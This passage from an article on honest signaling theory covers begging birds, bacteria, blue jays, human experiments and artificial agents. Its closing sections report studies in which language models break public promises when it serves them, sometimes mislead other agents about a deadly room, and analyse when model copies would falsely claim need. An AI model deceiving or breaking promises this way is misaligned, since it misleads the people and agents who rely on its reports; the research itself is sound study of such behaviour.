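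Fraser groups punishment and predation together as costs imposed by others, as opposed to costs of producing the signal. In the Sidney game, it matters more whether a cost falls on all signalers or only on liars. A predator that hears begging threatens hungry and full chicks alike, while a punisher that checks a chick's condition can spare the honest ones. This weakens one of Fraser's objections to the prediction about verifiable signals, which is that parents can't easily verify hunger, yet the main cost of begging seems to come from predators rather than the effort. But predation doesn't single out liars, and Lachmann and colleagues had used begging as an example of a signal that may have to be costly because parents can't easily verify hunger.

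*Evolution of honest signaling by social punishment* (Catteeuw, Han and Manderick, 2014) added punishment that also lowers the punisher's fitness to an evolutionary model of the Sidney game. Punishing liars made honesty much more common when conflict was moderate and signaling reduced the signaler's fitness little or not at all. When conflict was high and signaling reduced fitness substantially, punishing greedy responses helped instead. Punishing timid or worried individuals did not clearly help.

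The running example suggests why the target of punishment should depend on the degree of conflict. At k = 0.6 the donor is willing to help the needy, so deterring false requests is enough. At k = 0.4 the donor would lose 0.08 by helping even a signaler it knew to be needy. Penalizing liars would not change that, but a penalty of 0.08 for refusing would offset the loss. Requests would also need a higher cost to stay honest, because the healthy signaler's temptation to lie is 0.14 at this k.

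*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) also finds that the severity of punishment matters. Its model, which draws on research on social insects, has three castes that differ in aggressiveness, and individuals punish out of self-interest. Severe punishment eventually eliminated deception, but deception persisted when punishment was somewhat milder.

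### Refusing those who ask too often

When the same two players meet repeatedly, the donor can penalize a liar by no longer responding. At k = 0.6, a signaler averages 1.33 when requests are free and honest, and 1.05 if the donor never gives. A signaler who loses the donor's trust loses 0.28 per future encounter, while a lie gains it 0.06. If the donor always discovers lies afterwards and never trusts a liar again, the signaler does at least as well by being honest as long as the chance of another encounter after each one is at least 18 percent. If the donor discovers only one lie in five, that chance has to be at least 52 percent. Refusing takes no effort, but the donor also loses 0.04 per encounter compared with honest signaling.

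Rich and Zollman object that a parent usually can't find out whether a chick was really hungry when it begged. In their model, the donor tracks how often the signaler has asked, without detecting any individual lie. It grants every request while that frequency stays within a limit and otherwise gives nothing. If the limit equals m, the probability of need, the signaler does best by asking only when needy. In the running example, a granted request is worth 0.56 to a needy signaler and 0.06 to a healthy one, so a false request wastes part of a limited allowance. Requests can then be honest even when they are free.

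Other limits are stable too. The table shows three of them at k = 0.6, with free requests and half of all signalers needy.

| Highest frequency of requests allowed | Needy signalers who ask | Healthy signalers who ask | Signaler's inclusive fitness | Donor's inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | None | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| 50% | All | None | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| 68% | All | 36% | 1.34 | 1.27 |

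A strict limit leaves some needy signalers without help, while a generous one allows false requests. Above 68 percent, so many requests would be false that the donor would do better to give nothing. At 68 percent, the same share of healthy signalers ask as in the hybrid equilibrium, but here the donor grants every request.

This arrangement works only if the players meet repeatedly and the donor can recognize the signaler, remember how often it has asked, and apply a limit that fits how often need occurs. The donor can misjudge an honest signaler if the record is short. If need arises half the time and the donor allows requests in 60 percent of encounters, an honest signaler has a 17 percent chance of exceeding the limit over ten encounters, but less than a 2 percent chance over a hundred. An honest signaler that is needy unusually often, such as a sickly chick, would exceed the limit even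 if the donor kept a perfect record.

Rich and Zollman acknowledge that their model won't explain every case. Cuckoo chicks get more food from reed warblers by calling faster than the warblers' own chicks, a behavior that a limit on requests should discourage. The penalty would also be invisible under normal conditions, because honest signalers never trigger it. To find it, an experimenter would have to make a chick seem to beg far more often than usual and see whether its parents stop responding.

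## Tests on animals, microbes and people

Most tests of these models use nestling birds, because researchers can make a chick hungry or full and then watch how it begs. They can't observe a chick's losses *a* and *b* directly, so they usually test the direction of an effect rather than its size. For example, they test whether begging harms the chick at all, or whether less related chicks beg less honestly.

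### What begging costs a chick

In two sets of measurements, begging tree swallow chicks used energy at only 1.27 and 1.28 times their resting rate, even though their stretching, gaping and wing-flapping look strenuous. House wren chicks show a similar increase.

The chicks in these studies begged as hard as they chose to, so the studies measured the cost of normal begging rather than exaggerated begging. Rebecca Kilner came closer to measuring the cost of exaggeration by making canary chicks beg excessively while controlling how much food they received. The extra begging slowed their growth, and daily growth in canaries strongly predicts survival to independence. The chicks with the greatest potential to gain weight suffered most. The cost of begging therefore seems to vary with a chick's condition in canaries, and Számadó and colleagues considered whether it does so to be the most important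 open question.

Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence on the costs of begging. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* (2012) reports that southern shrike nestlings lose more through weakened immunity than they gain by begging more. Testing the models requires this comparison between the cost and benefit of exaggeration. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* (2014) reports costs that did not appear in the short term, so some earlier experiments may have found no cost because they ended too soon. But Parejo-Pulido and colleagues concluded in 2025 that escalated begging does not compromise nestlings' health.

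Begging can also attract predators. When researchers played begging calls at artificial nests containing quail eggs, predators destroyed those nests before silent ones nearby. The caller's nestmates share the risk. If a nest's four full siblings would otherwise all survive, and one chick's calling adds a 1 percent chance that a predator takes the whole nest, the caller's inclusive fitness falls by 0.01 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.025, two and a half times its own added risk.

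A low measured signal cost doesn't refute honest signaling. Kane and Zollman note that it is consistent with individuals across a broad range of need sharing one signal, with costs that fall only on liars, and with the hybrid equilibrium. It is evidence only against the claim that honest signalers must incur a substantial cost.

Another difficulty is that the model and the measurements use different units. In the running example, a signal must lower the signaller's chance of survival by at least 0.06 to be believable, but nobody knows how to convert a 28 percent rise in energy use, lasting a few seconds, into a chance of survival. Measuring survival directly would take a very large experiment. If 70 percent of chicks normally survive and extra begging lowers that to 64 percent, researchers would need about 960 chicks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the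 usual 5 percent significance level.

### How much begging reveals

Hungrier chicks beg harder in nearly every species tested. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, by Tomas Redondo and Daniel Parejo-Pulido, lists 33 studies of begging posture. In 32 of them, chicks stretched further when they had gone longer without food or had eaten less. Total calling rose with hunger in 24 of 27 studies.

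Such correlations rule out little beyond an outcome in which begging carries no information. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, citing Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger, point out that partly honest communication would produce them too. In the running example's hybrid at k = 0.6, all needy signalers and 36 percent of healthy ones ask, so the correlation between needing and asking is 0.68. A completely honest population would show the same correlation if each signaler made the wrong display 16 percent of the time.

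The two can still be told apart, because the hybrid's errors all run in one direction. Healthy signalers sometimes ask, but needy ones never stay silent. The models differ in other ways that researchers could look for:

| | Honest signals with random errors | Broad classes of need | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy signalers sometimes fail to ask | Yes | No | No |
| Equally healthy signalers behave differently | Yes | No | Yes |
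| Identical donors respond differently to the same request | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of a slightly costlier request | None | Fewer signalers ask | Donors grant more requests, and false requests stay as common |

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido studied spotless starlings nesting in boxes in central Spain. They filmed 24 wild broods of six-day-old chicks for three hours each, covering 934 feedings, and an observer scored each chick's posture from 0 (no begging) to 4 (fully stretched). They also took two chicks from each of 25 other nests into the laboratory and played them a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal.

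In the wild broods, time since the last meal explained 7.8 percent of the variation in a chick's highest posture and 5.6 percent of the variation in the order in which chicks began begging. The researchers calculated that watching both posture and order would reduce a parent's uncertainty about that time by about 4 percent at most. On average, the times since feeding associated with any two postures overlapped by 76 percent.

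In the laboratory, chicks stretched fully in 19 percent of displays after 30 minutes without food, 36 percent after 60 and 48 percent after 90. If the three times are equally likely, seeing a full stretch raises the chance, for a parent, that the chick has gone 90 minutes without food from 33 to 47 percent. Intermediate postures revealed very little about intermediate hunger. Chicks usually reached their highest posture at once and then sank back through the lower ones, so a half-stretched chick had often just been fully stretched.

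These results fit poorly with the idea that chicks give a separate signal for every level of need. When Redondo and Parejo-Pulido grouped the postures in different ways, a division into "down" and "up" gave the most consistent code in both settings, and finer codes were not reliably more informative. They conclude that models with broad classes of need fit begging better. They also take seriously the alternative that some of the display serves mainly to catch a parent's attention. Parents took under four seconds on average to hand over the food, usually brought one item, and favored whichever chick begged first.

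The study is inconclusive, partly because time since a meal is only a stand-in for need. Smaller chicks stretched further than larger ones after the same time without food, as they might if they needed food more. A signal could therefore track need closely even if it were only loosely related to time since the last meal. The researchers filmed during the morning peak, when a chick waited about 17 minutes between meals, so many differences in hunger may have been too small to matter to a parent.

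Redondo and Parejo-Pulido leave the hybrid to future work, but their data offer some evidence about it. About half of the displays after 90 minutes without food fell short of a full stretch, and a fifth of those after 30 minutes reached one. Errors therefore went in both directions, which looks more like noise than like the simplest hybrid. That inference fails if some chicks are not in real need after 90 minutes without food.

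Earlier studies probably overstated how much begging reveals about hunger. Individual chicks differ in how strongly hunger changes their begging, and none of the earlier studies the researchers reviewed had accounted for this statistically. When the researchers ignored these differences in their own analysis, the number of call features that seemed to reflect hunger rose from three to at least six.

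### Whether relatives are more honest

The two-state game predicts that free requests become honest once relatedness passes a threshold. Relatedness varies too little within most species to test this, so researchers compare species. Shana Caro, Stuart West and Ashleigh Griffin compared 60 bird species in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* (2016), measuring honesty by how closely the intensity of begging followed chicks' long-term need. Begging was less honest in species where chicks competed with nestmates, where their parents were likely to breed again, and where a parent's death or change of partner made future siblings likely to be half-siblings.

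Only the last of these results is directly about relatedness, and it started a dispute. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, argued that divorce shouldn't matter because both parents breed with new partners, giving a chick two sets of half-siblings (each related to it by 0.25) in place of one set of full siblings (related by 0.5). They dropped divorce from the analysis and classified 63 species only by whether both parents were likely to survive to the next season. The difference in honesty between the two groups was −0.026, with a standard error of 0.098.

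Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, replied that this argument counts offspring the chick did nothing to produce. Suppose a chick begs less, leaving each parent a benefit B to spend on future young. If the parents stay together, full siblings receive 2B, which the chick values at 2B × 0.5 = B. If they divorce, two sets of half-siblings receive B each, which the chick values at 2B × 0.25 = 0.5B. Any resources the new partners bring don't count towards the chick's benefit, because its restraint did not create them.

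Levin and colleagues also built a small model with two breeding seasons, in which chicks in the first season can take a share of their parents' resources from those in the second. If parents divorce with probability D, the stable share is

8/(3(4 − D)).

It rises from two thirds when parents never divorce to eight ninths when they always do. The model is about how much to take, which serves as a proxy for honesty, and it includes no signals.

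Levin and colleagues have the better theoretical argument for birds, in which the work of feeding young limits reproduction. Extra young after divorce could make up for the lower relatedness only if breeding success doubled. In 15 species with suitable data, divorce raised the number of young by only 37 percent on average.

The evidence is weaker. Both sides agree that a parent's death lowers a chick's stake in future broods. By the same arithmetic, death should lower that stake more than divorce does, to 0.25B, because only one parent is left to breed. Yet Bebbington and Kingma found no effect of death alone. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of nearly 0.2 in either direction. Ignoring divorce also puts some species with many half-siblings in the full-sibling group, which would hide part of any real effect. A further analysis by Levin and colleagues found that death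 and divorce together predicted less honesty, even after allowing for the reproductive benefits of divorce, but it covered only 15 species and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

Brood size also complicates the comparison. According to the University of Oxford's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings*, the most honest species tend to be long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses and shearwaters. Great tits and blackbirds, which have larger broods and often change mates, are among the least honest. Bebbington and Kingma confirmed that species whose parents stay together have smaller broods. Levin and colleagues reply that the original analysis controlled for brood size and that the two measures overlapped too little to distort it. Chicks also don't always signal need. In poor and unpredictable environments, they tend to signal their quality, and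 parents may feed the strongest first. A weak link between begging and need in such a species wouldn't show that its chicks are dishonest.

If the pattern is real, it bears on which equilibrium birds have reached, because the models disagree about what divorce should do:

- With a separate costly signal for every level of need, begging stays completely honest and becomes more costly. In Godfray's model, the cost of honest begging rises from 1.5 to 1.75 times the parent's loss when the chick's weight on future young falls from 0.5 to 0.25.
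- With free signals for broad classes, begging reveals less as relatedness falls. In the continuous Sidney game, its value to the donor falls from about 20 percent of the value of full information at k = 0.5 to about 5 percent at k = 0.25.
- In the hybrid, false requests depend on the donor's stake in the signaler. If k_D stays at 0.6, 36 percent of healthy signalers ask falsely whatever their own stake is. With a signal cost of 0.03, lowering k_S from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the share of requests granted from a half to a sixth.

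The finding that begging is less honest in species with more divorce therefore best fits signaling in broad classes. It also fits a population that has moved from honest free requests to the hybrid equilibrium, but not one that was always in that equilibrium.

In *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness* (1994), Briskie, Naugler and Leech found that nestlings begged more intensely in species whose nestmates were less closely related. They suggested that such begging can evolve when females mate with several males or when other birds lay eggs in the nest. Dishonest chicks might beg harder, but so might honest chicks whose signals have come to reduce their fitness more, so loudness alone doesn't show whether begging is honest.

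The greater ani, a cuckoo in which several unrelated pairs lay their eggs in one nest, appears to be an exception. Dishonesty was expected to be common in such species, but *Begging is an honest signal of hunger* reports that hungrier nestlings begged more intensely in nearly 2,500 feedings filmed at 10 nests. In the continuous game, free signals can't be stable when rivals have no stake in each other, so something else must keep these chicks at least partly honest. The honesty may be coarse. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido cite work on the same species by Savagian and Riehl, in which posture reflected hunger mainly through the difference between the most intense begging and none.

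### Signals between bacteria

Many bacteria release a signal molecule and respond once enough of it has built up around them, often by making substances that benefit the whole group. Biologists call this quorum sensing. It suits tests of how relatedness affects signaling, because experimenters can choose how many strains start each group and watch them evolve over hundreds of generations.

Roman Popat and colleagues used this approach with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and reported in 2015 that signaling broke down more at low relatedness than at high relatedness. The mutants that spread signaled less and responded less. In the terms of the Sidney game, the population moved toward the outcome in which neither side takes part. The researchers did not find the manipulative signaling that theory had predicted at intermediate relatedness.

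*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) offers one possible reason why bacterial lies might be rare. It uses a computer model of bacteria on a grid, with separate genes controlling whether they cooperate, signal and respond. Cooperating releases a baseline amount of signal with no further loss of fitness, while a liar loses fitness by making the same signal. Liars evolved only when signaling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even then they remained extremely rare. Only liars bear this penalty, and no other bacterium has to punish them. How far the result applies to real bacteria depends on whether their signals are by-products of cooperating.

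### Raising the price of a lie

To show that a signal's cost causes honesty, an experimenter has to change the cost while keeping everything else the same. Comparisons between species can't do this, and it is nearly impossible in a nest. Polnaszek and Stephens did it in *Why not lie?* (2014) by training pairs of captive blue jays to play a signaling game for food.

The two birds sat in adjacent cages. Red lights that only the sender could see showed whether the state of that trial was "true" or "false". The sender then hopped onto one of two perches, and the receiver saw this and chose a perch of its own. The receiver earned food if its choice matched the state. In one treatment, a match also earned the sender food, so the birds' interests agreed. In the other, the sender gained when the receiver acted as if the state were "true", whatever the lights showed. To change the cost of signaling,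 the experimenters made the sender fly back and forth a number of times before it could use a perch.

When senders and receivers had the same interests, senders were consistently honest, whatever the cost. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived receivers if the cost was low, but did so much less as it rose. Receivers followed signals more often when the signals were reliable.

The jay experiment closely matches the Sidney game on the signaler's side. Számadó and Penn (2015), in *Why does costly signalling evolve?*, point out that the jays' signal cost the same in both states while its benefit differed, as in Maynard Smith's model. With no relatedness, the condition a ≥ c + kd ≥ b reduces to a ≥ c ≥ b, so the signal must cost at least what a deceiver would gain and at most what an honest sender would gain. The receiver's side differs because a Sidney donor with k = 0 never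 gives, whereas a jay receiver needed no stake in its partner, since the experimenters rewarded it for being right.

Számadó and Penn praise the experiment but dispute that it supports the handicap principle. They argue that it contradicts Zahavi's claim that all honest signals need a handicap, because signals were honest without a cost when sender and receiver shared interests. Receivers also couldn't see the sender's flights, so they weren't judging it by how much effort it wasted. Imposing a cost only in the "false" state would have kept signals honest just as well, so honest senders bore a cost only because the experimenters chose to impose one.

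They also suggest that the flights resemble an index, a signal that physical constraints make impossible to fake. That seems less convincing, since a jay could make the flights and still lie, and the experiment worked by making such lies unprofitable. Their broader objection is harder to answer. The experiment shows that an imposed cost can maintain honesty in jays that learn to be honest, but it doesn't show how natural selection would produce that honesty.

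The experiment distinguishes complete honesty from its alternatives, but it doesn't show whether the birds at low signal cost were learning slowly or cycling around a hybrid equilibrium. Raising the cost in several small steps, all below the level that deters lying, would help to distinguish these. In a hybrid equilibrium, deception would stay equally common at every step, whereas imperfect learners would probably deceive a little less each time the cost rose.

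### People in the laboratory

Apparently no published experiment has had people play the Sidney game itself, in which each player has a fixed stake in the other's payoff. The closest tests use signaling games between strangers who have no such stake.

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács recruited 196 students in Budapest. Signalers had high or low quality and sent a strong or a weak signal. Every signaler who received the resource earned 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount for giving to a high-quality signaler or refusing a low-quality one. The researchers varied two things separately, in nine combinations:

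- **The cost of honesty.** A high-quality signaler who sent the strong signal lost 100 forints, lost nothing or gained 100.
- **The added cost of the strong signal over the weak one.** This was zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality signalers and 200 for high-quality ones.

The second factor affected honesty much more than the first. When low-quality signalers faced the higher added cost, communication was highly honest even when high-quality signalers gained money by sending the strong signal. This is good evidence that people respond to what a lie would cost them, and that signals can be honest without honest signalers losing anything.

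The Budapest experiment doesn't test Maynard Smith's original mechanism, which relies on needy signalers gaining more from the resource than healthy ones. Both types gained 1,200 forints, so a signal cost that was equal for both couldn't have deterred only one of them. The experiment can distinguish complete honesty from pooling, in which both types send the same signal, but it included no treatment designed to produce a hybrid of the two.

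Hannah Rubin, Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and Simon Huttegger tested the hybrid equilibrium with human participants. Their study first appeared in 2015 as *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* and later as *Communication without common interest* (2020). In one game, the signal's cost was too low to align the interests of sender and receiver. In the other, their interests agreed from the start. Partial communication developed in the first game despite the conflict of interest, as the hybrid equilibrium predicts. Számadó and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't show whether signal costs or trade-offs were responsible.

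Another possible explanation, which doesn't apply to starlings, is that some people dislike lying. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* cites several experiments, starting with one by Uri Gneezy in 2005, in which some participants told the truth although a lie would have paid them more. *Deceptive Communication* found that senders whose interests conflicted with the receiver's preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth. Experiments on Crawford and Sobel's model find the same tendency. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang reported in 2006 that senders revealed less as their interests moved further from the receiver's, as the theory predicts. But at every level of conflict, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers trusted them more than it predicts.

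A dislike of lying works like a penalty that falls only on false requests, and it can have a large effect even if not everyone shares it. In the running example at k = 0.6, donors do best to grant free requests as long as no more than 36 percent of healthy signalers ask. If 64 percent of people won't lie, the other 36 percent can lie every time and still be believed. The share of false requests would be the same as in the hybrid, but donors would grant all of them, whereas donors in the hybrid refuse some.

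A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could give each player its own points plus 60 percent of its partner's, which would reproduce k = 0.6 without the accounting problems that arise with genes. They could then deduct 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 points from signalers for each request. In the hybrid equilibrium, donors should grant about 17, 50 and 83 percent of requests, respectively, and false requests should be equally common at all three deductions. If requests are believable because people dislike lying, donors should grant nearly all of them even at the smallest deduction.

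## Artificial agents with partly shared goals

With software agents, an experimenter can set k directly by adding part of the partner's payoff to each agent's reward. The same pair can also play hundreds of rounds, which makes it easier to see what they learn.

### Learners that play the Sidney game

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had artificial agents play the Sidney game using Q-learning, in which an agent estimates what each action is worth in each situation, updates the estimate after every round, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward was inclusive fitness. Signalers could stay silent, send a weak signal (c = 0.25) or send a strong one (c = 0.75). For each of three sets of payoffs, the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for 500 rounds each. Agents chose their actions at random for the first 50 rounds.

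The table gives the most common result for each set, in the notation used here. As in Maynard Smith's version, *a* is 1.

| k | b | d | Signalers that learned silence | Donors' most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

The three games the researchers ran offer no incentive for honest signaling, but their conclusion that the Sidney game offers none is not true in general.

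In each reported case, the signaler was either always needy or never needy, so signals carried no information for the donor. Varying need would not have made signals useful with these payoffs, because the donor does best by giving only to the needy when k is between d/a and d/b. That range is 0.8 to 1 in the first case, 0.10 to 0.11 in the second, and 0.05 to 0.2 in the third, and k falls outside it in all three. Even a donor that knew the signaler's exact state would have done best by always keeping the resource in the first case and always giving it in the other two.

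The donors may not have been able to respond to signals. The paper describes a game in which the donor sees the signal before acting, but it defines a learner's situation as the two actions of the previous round. None of the six possible situations includes the current signal, so a donor built this way can't learn to give only on request.

The mathematical argument has a similar gap. It compares signaling with silence while holding the donor's action constant, which makes any signal a waste. But a signal is meant to change that action. In the second case, if the donor gives only on request, a needy signaler gets 1.47 by sending the weak signal and 0.80 by staying silent. The argument does show that silence and unconditional giving can be stable together, under the same condition that Bergstrom and Lachmann gave for an uninformed donor, but not that this is the only stable outcome.

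A fairer test would redraw the signaler's need each round, let the donor see the current signal, and use payoffs such as k = 0.8, b = 0.3 and d = 0.4, with a signal that doesn't reduce the signaler's payoff. Both players then do better with honest requests than with silence and unconditional giving, as in the earlier calculation. Asking when needy would never be worse for the signaler than silence, so learners would have some chance of discovering it.

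The percentages also depend on how the agents learn. At k = 0.8, once the donor always gave, silence was worth 0.25 more per round than a weak signal, yet fewer than half of signalers learned to stay silent. The researchers suggest that the agents may have explored too little. After the first 50 rounds, each agent made only about five random moves. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies a more general problem. A learner can treat its partner as part of a fixed environment only if the partner's behavior is fixed, but here both agents were changing at once.

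### Robots evolved at different levels of relatedness

Experiments with robots come closer to testing whether relatedness makes signals honest. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved simulated robots for 500 generations. Colonies of ten searched an arena for food while avoiding poison. Food and poison both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only up close. Robots could also emit blue light, which did not itself lower their fitness. A robot that did this beside the food helped others find it but risked being pushed away, because only eight robots could feed at once.

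Each colony had ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the researchers bred from either the best individuals or the best colonies. Blue light improved foraging in three of the four combinations. The exception was unrelated robots selected individually, which evolved to light up away from the food. In 17 of 20 populations, robots were still drawn to the light that misled them.

Honest populations differed in the code they used. Among clones selected at the colony level, robots lit up near the food in 12 populations and near the poison in eight. The food code worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197 for the poison code, but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. As in the Sidney game, a change by signalers or receivers alone would have disrupted communication.

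In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller later compared five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each. They measured how reliably the direction of blue light predicted the direction of food. Both this reliability (correlation of 0.58) and foraging performance (0.64) rose with relatedness. When the researchers made robots blind to blue light, performance no longer depended on relatedness, which suggests that signals caused the difference in performance.

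How often the robots lit up had almost no correlation with relatedness (0.10). This supports the earlier caution about begging birds that the amount of signaling is not a measure of its honesty.

These experiments support the general claim that shared interests promote honesty, but they don't test the Sidney game's thresholds. The informed robot gives something up by signaling, whereas in the Sidney game the donor gives something up. The researchers also didn't measure equivalents of *a*, *b* and *d*, so the results can't be compared with a predicted threshold.

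Even unrelated robots didn't completely stop informing each other. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots at first lit up at random. Because they gathered around the food, the light was brighter there and revealed the food's location. Selection then favored robots that went dark near food, and the information in the light fell after generation 16. But as the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so hiding became less important. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 percent lit up there more than half the time.

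The same feedback limits lying in the hybrid equilibrium, where distrust reduces the benefit of false requests. The robots' variety instead persisted because mutation kept producing robots that lit up near food, and selection against them had become too weak to remove them.

### Learners that share a reward

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), pairs of learning agents negotiated over how to divide goods and could exchange symbols with no fixed meaning. Selfish agents failed to negotiate through these free messages, but agents that took each other's reward into account used them effectively. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, explains that the agents that succeeded each received the pair's combined reward, and describes a similar failure among self-interested agents in other social dilemmas.

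In the Sidney game's terms, selfish agents have k = 0 and agents that receive the combined reward have k = 1. Comparing the two therefore leaves out intermediate values of k, where the theory predicts coarse or partly honest signals.

Other learning experiments vary how much the agents' interests conflict. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Condorelli and Furlan simulated reinforcement learners in Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased sender and found that messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew.

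### Language models with a reason to mislead

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders in the same game, where the sender knows a number and wants the receiver to overshoot it by a bias β. The models had not learned by playing this game, so their behavior came from their general training.

The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the models revealed. It omits one model that often broke the required format. A score of 1 means the message fully reveals the number, and 0 means it reveals nothing.

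| Bias β | Ranges in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models usually reported the true number plus their bias rather than a broad range. With a bias of 0.12, for example, a sender given 0.30 would report 0.42. A receiver that knows this pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover the true number. Telling the models to maximize payoff rather than be honest made very little difference.

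This openness is weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness would not have benefited the sender. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned which numbers went with which messages. A sender with a bias of 0.12 loses an average of 0.014 against this receiver by exaggerating transparently, and 0.050 by using the two equilibrium ranges. At least some of the models were able to be vague. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models often stated a correct range. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show what models would do if vagueness benefited them.

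*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading language models easily break public promises when doing so serves their interests. In *Four Bridges* (2026), an informed agent could warn or mislead uninformed agents about a room that would kill them. Behavior varied between models, even ones from the same developer, and some models mixed honesty with deception. Honest behavior often had little effect. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94 percent of all runs, and the rate differed only when the informed agent's behavior was classed as disclosure.

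Free messages can still help when goals conflict. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of models claim shares of a limited supply, with and without conversation. In the most competitive condition reported, conversation raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 percent. Much of the gain probably came from coordination rather than honest reports of need. Conversation raised the share of rounds that stayed within the supply from 21.8 to 69.5 percent. Two agents that both want more can still agree to limit their claims so that neither ruins the round for the other.

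### What k can stand for

In biology, k usually measures kinship. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes inclusive fitness more broadly, as an indication of how closely a robot's interests align with those of its relatives. Artificial agents can share interests in several ways, and k means something different in each. Except where a study is named, the rest of this section is inferred from the game's payoffs.

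The simplest way to interpret k is as the weight on the partner's reward relative to the agent's own. If a developer rewards each agent with its own score plus 60 percent of its partner's, k is 0.6. If the developer instead uses a weighted average, with weight s on the partner's score and 1 − s on the agent's own, only the ratio of the weights matters, so k = s/(1 − s). A value of s = 0.375 gives k = 0.6, and an equal split gives k = 1.

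The scores also have to be in comparable units. Suppose each agent gets 60 percent of the other's score, but the developer doubles the scale of the donor's score. Measured in the original units, the signaler's weight on the donor rises to 1.2 and the donor's weight on the signaler falls to 0.3. In the running example the donor needs a weight of at least 0.5, so it would stop helping even though both weights in the reward formula are still 0.6.

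Agents can also share interests because their principals, the people or organizations they act for, overlap. Suppose that each agent cares about the total welfare of its principals, and that its gains and losses are spread evenly over them. The weight that each agent, whether signaler or donor, places on the other is then the fraction of the other's principals whom it also serves.

These fractions can be quite different:

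| Clients | k_D | k_S | Free requests in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signaler has 10, and the donor serves 6 of them and nobody else | 0.6 | 1 | Honest |
| The donor has 10, and the signaler serves 6 of them and nobody else | 1 | 0.6 | Unreliable; the donor gives to everyone |

The signaler and donor share the same six clients in both rows. In the first row, the signaler represents everyone who would lose from a false request, so it has no reason to make one. In the second, it doesn't represent four of the donor's clients and gives their interests no weight. Both cases assume that the agents faithfully pursue their clients' interests, which is a separate problem.

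### Copies of one model

Identical weights (the numbers set in training) don't give two copies of a model the same goal if each copy is rewarded for something different. Such copies therefore don't fully share interests the way clones with k = 1 do.

Suppose two copies are working on separate tasks and one has a spare block of computing time. The numbers from the running example can stand for each copy's chance of finishing its task. Without the block, the other copy finishes with probability 0.2 if it is stuck and 0.7 if it is only a little behind, and with the block it is certain to finish. Giving the block away lowers the holder's chance from 1 to 0.6.

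If the developer rewards each copy only for its own task, k is zero for both. A copy that is a little behind can raise its chance of success from 0.7 to 1 by claiming to be stuck, and the holder's loss doesn't affect its reward. The holder also has no reason to give. Even if the copies could predict each other perfectly, it wouldn't help, because the holder would correctly predict that the other copy would lie.

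The two copies also face different decisions, since one asks and the other gives. Even if a copy assumes that every copy in its position will choose as it does, lying has a downside for it only if it will also be rewarded for tasks in which it is the holder.

The incentives change if a developer chooses one policy in advance for both roles and judges it by the average result. With free requests and both states equally common, the main options are:

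| Policy | Asking copy finishes | Holding copy finishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only when stuck, and give on request | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Always ask, and give on request | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Never give | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.725 |

Honesty now gives the highest average because that average includes both the gain of 0.3 from a false request and the loss of 0.4 from granting it. The policy is chosen as if k were 1, although each copy still works on its own task.

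A shared policy works only if the copies keep to it once they know their roles. A copy that recalculates what is best for its own task will lie when it is a little behind. Training can also undo the advantage of a shared policy by teaching a single network to act selfishly in both roles. This can happen if training adjusts requests using only the asking copy's reward and responses using only the holder's. To avoid this, developers would have to credit each action with both copies' rewards or compare whole policies by their average results.

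The closest experimental evidence comes from the cloned robots of Floreano and colleagues. Even when the researchers scored each robot individually, clones evolved useful signals, because a genome that produced misleading signals would mislead robots with the same genome. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found the same contrast between clones and other partners without signals. Robots that always worked with their own clones evolved to help them, while robots with random partners avoided helping.

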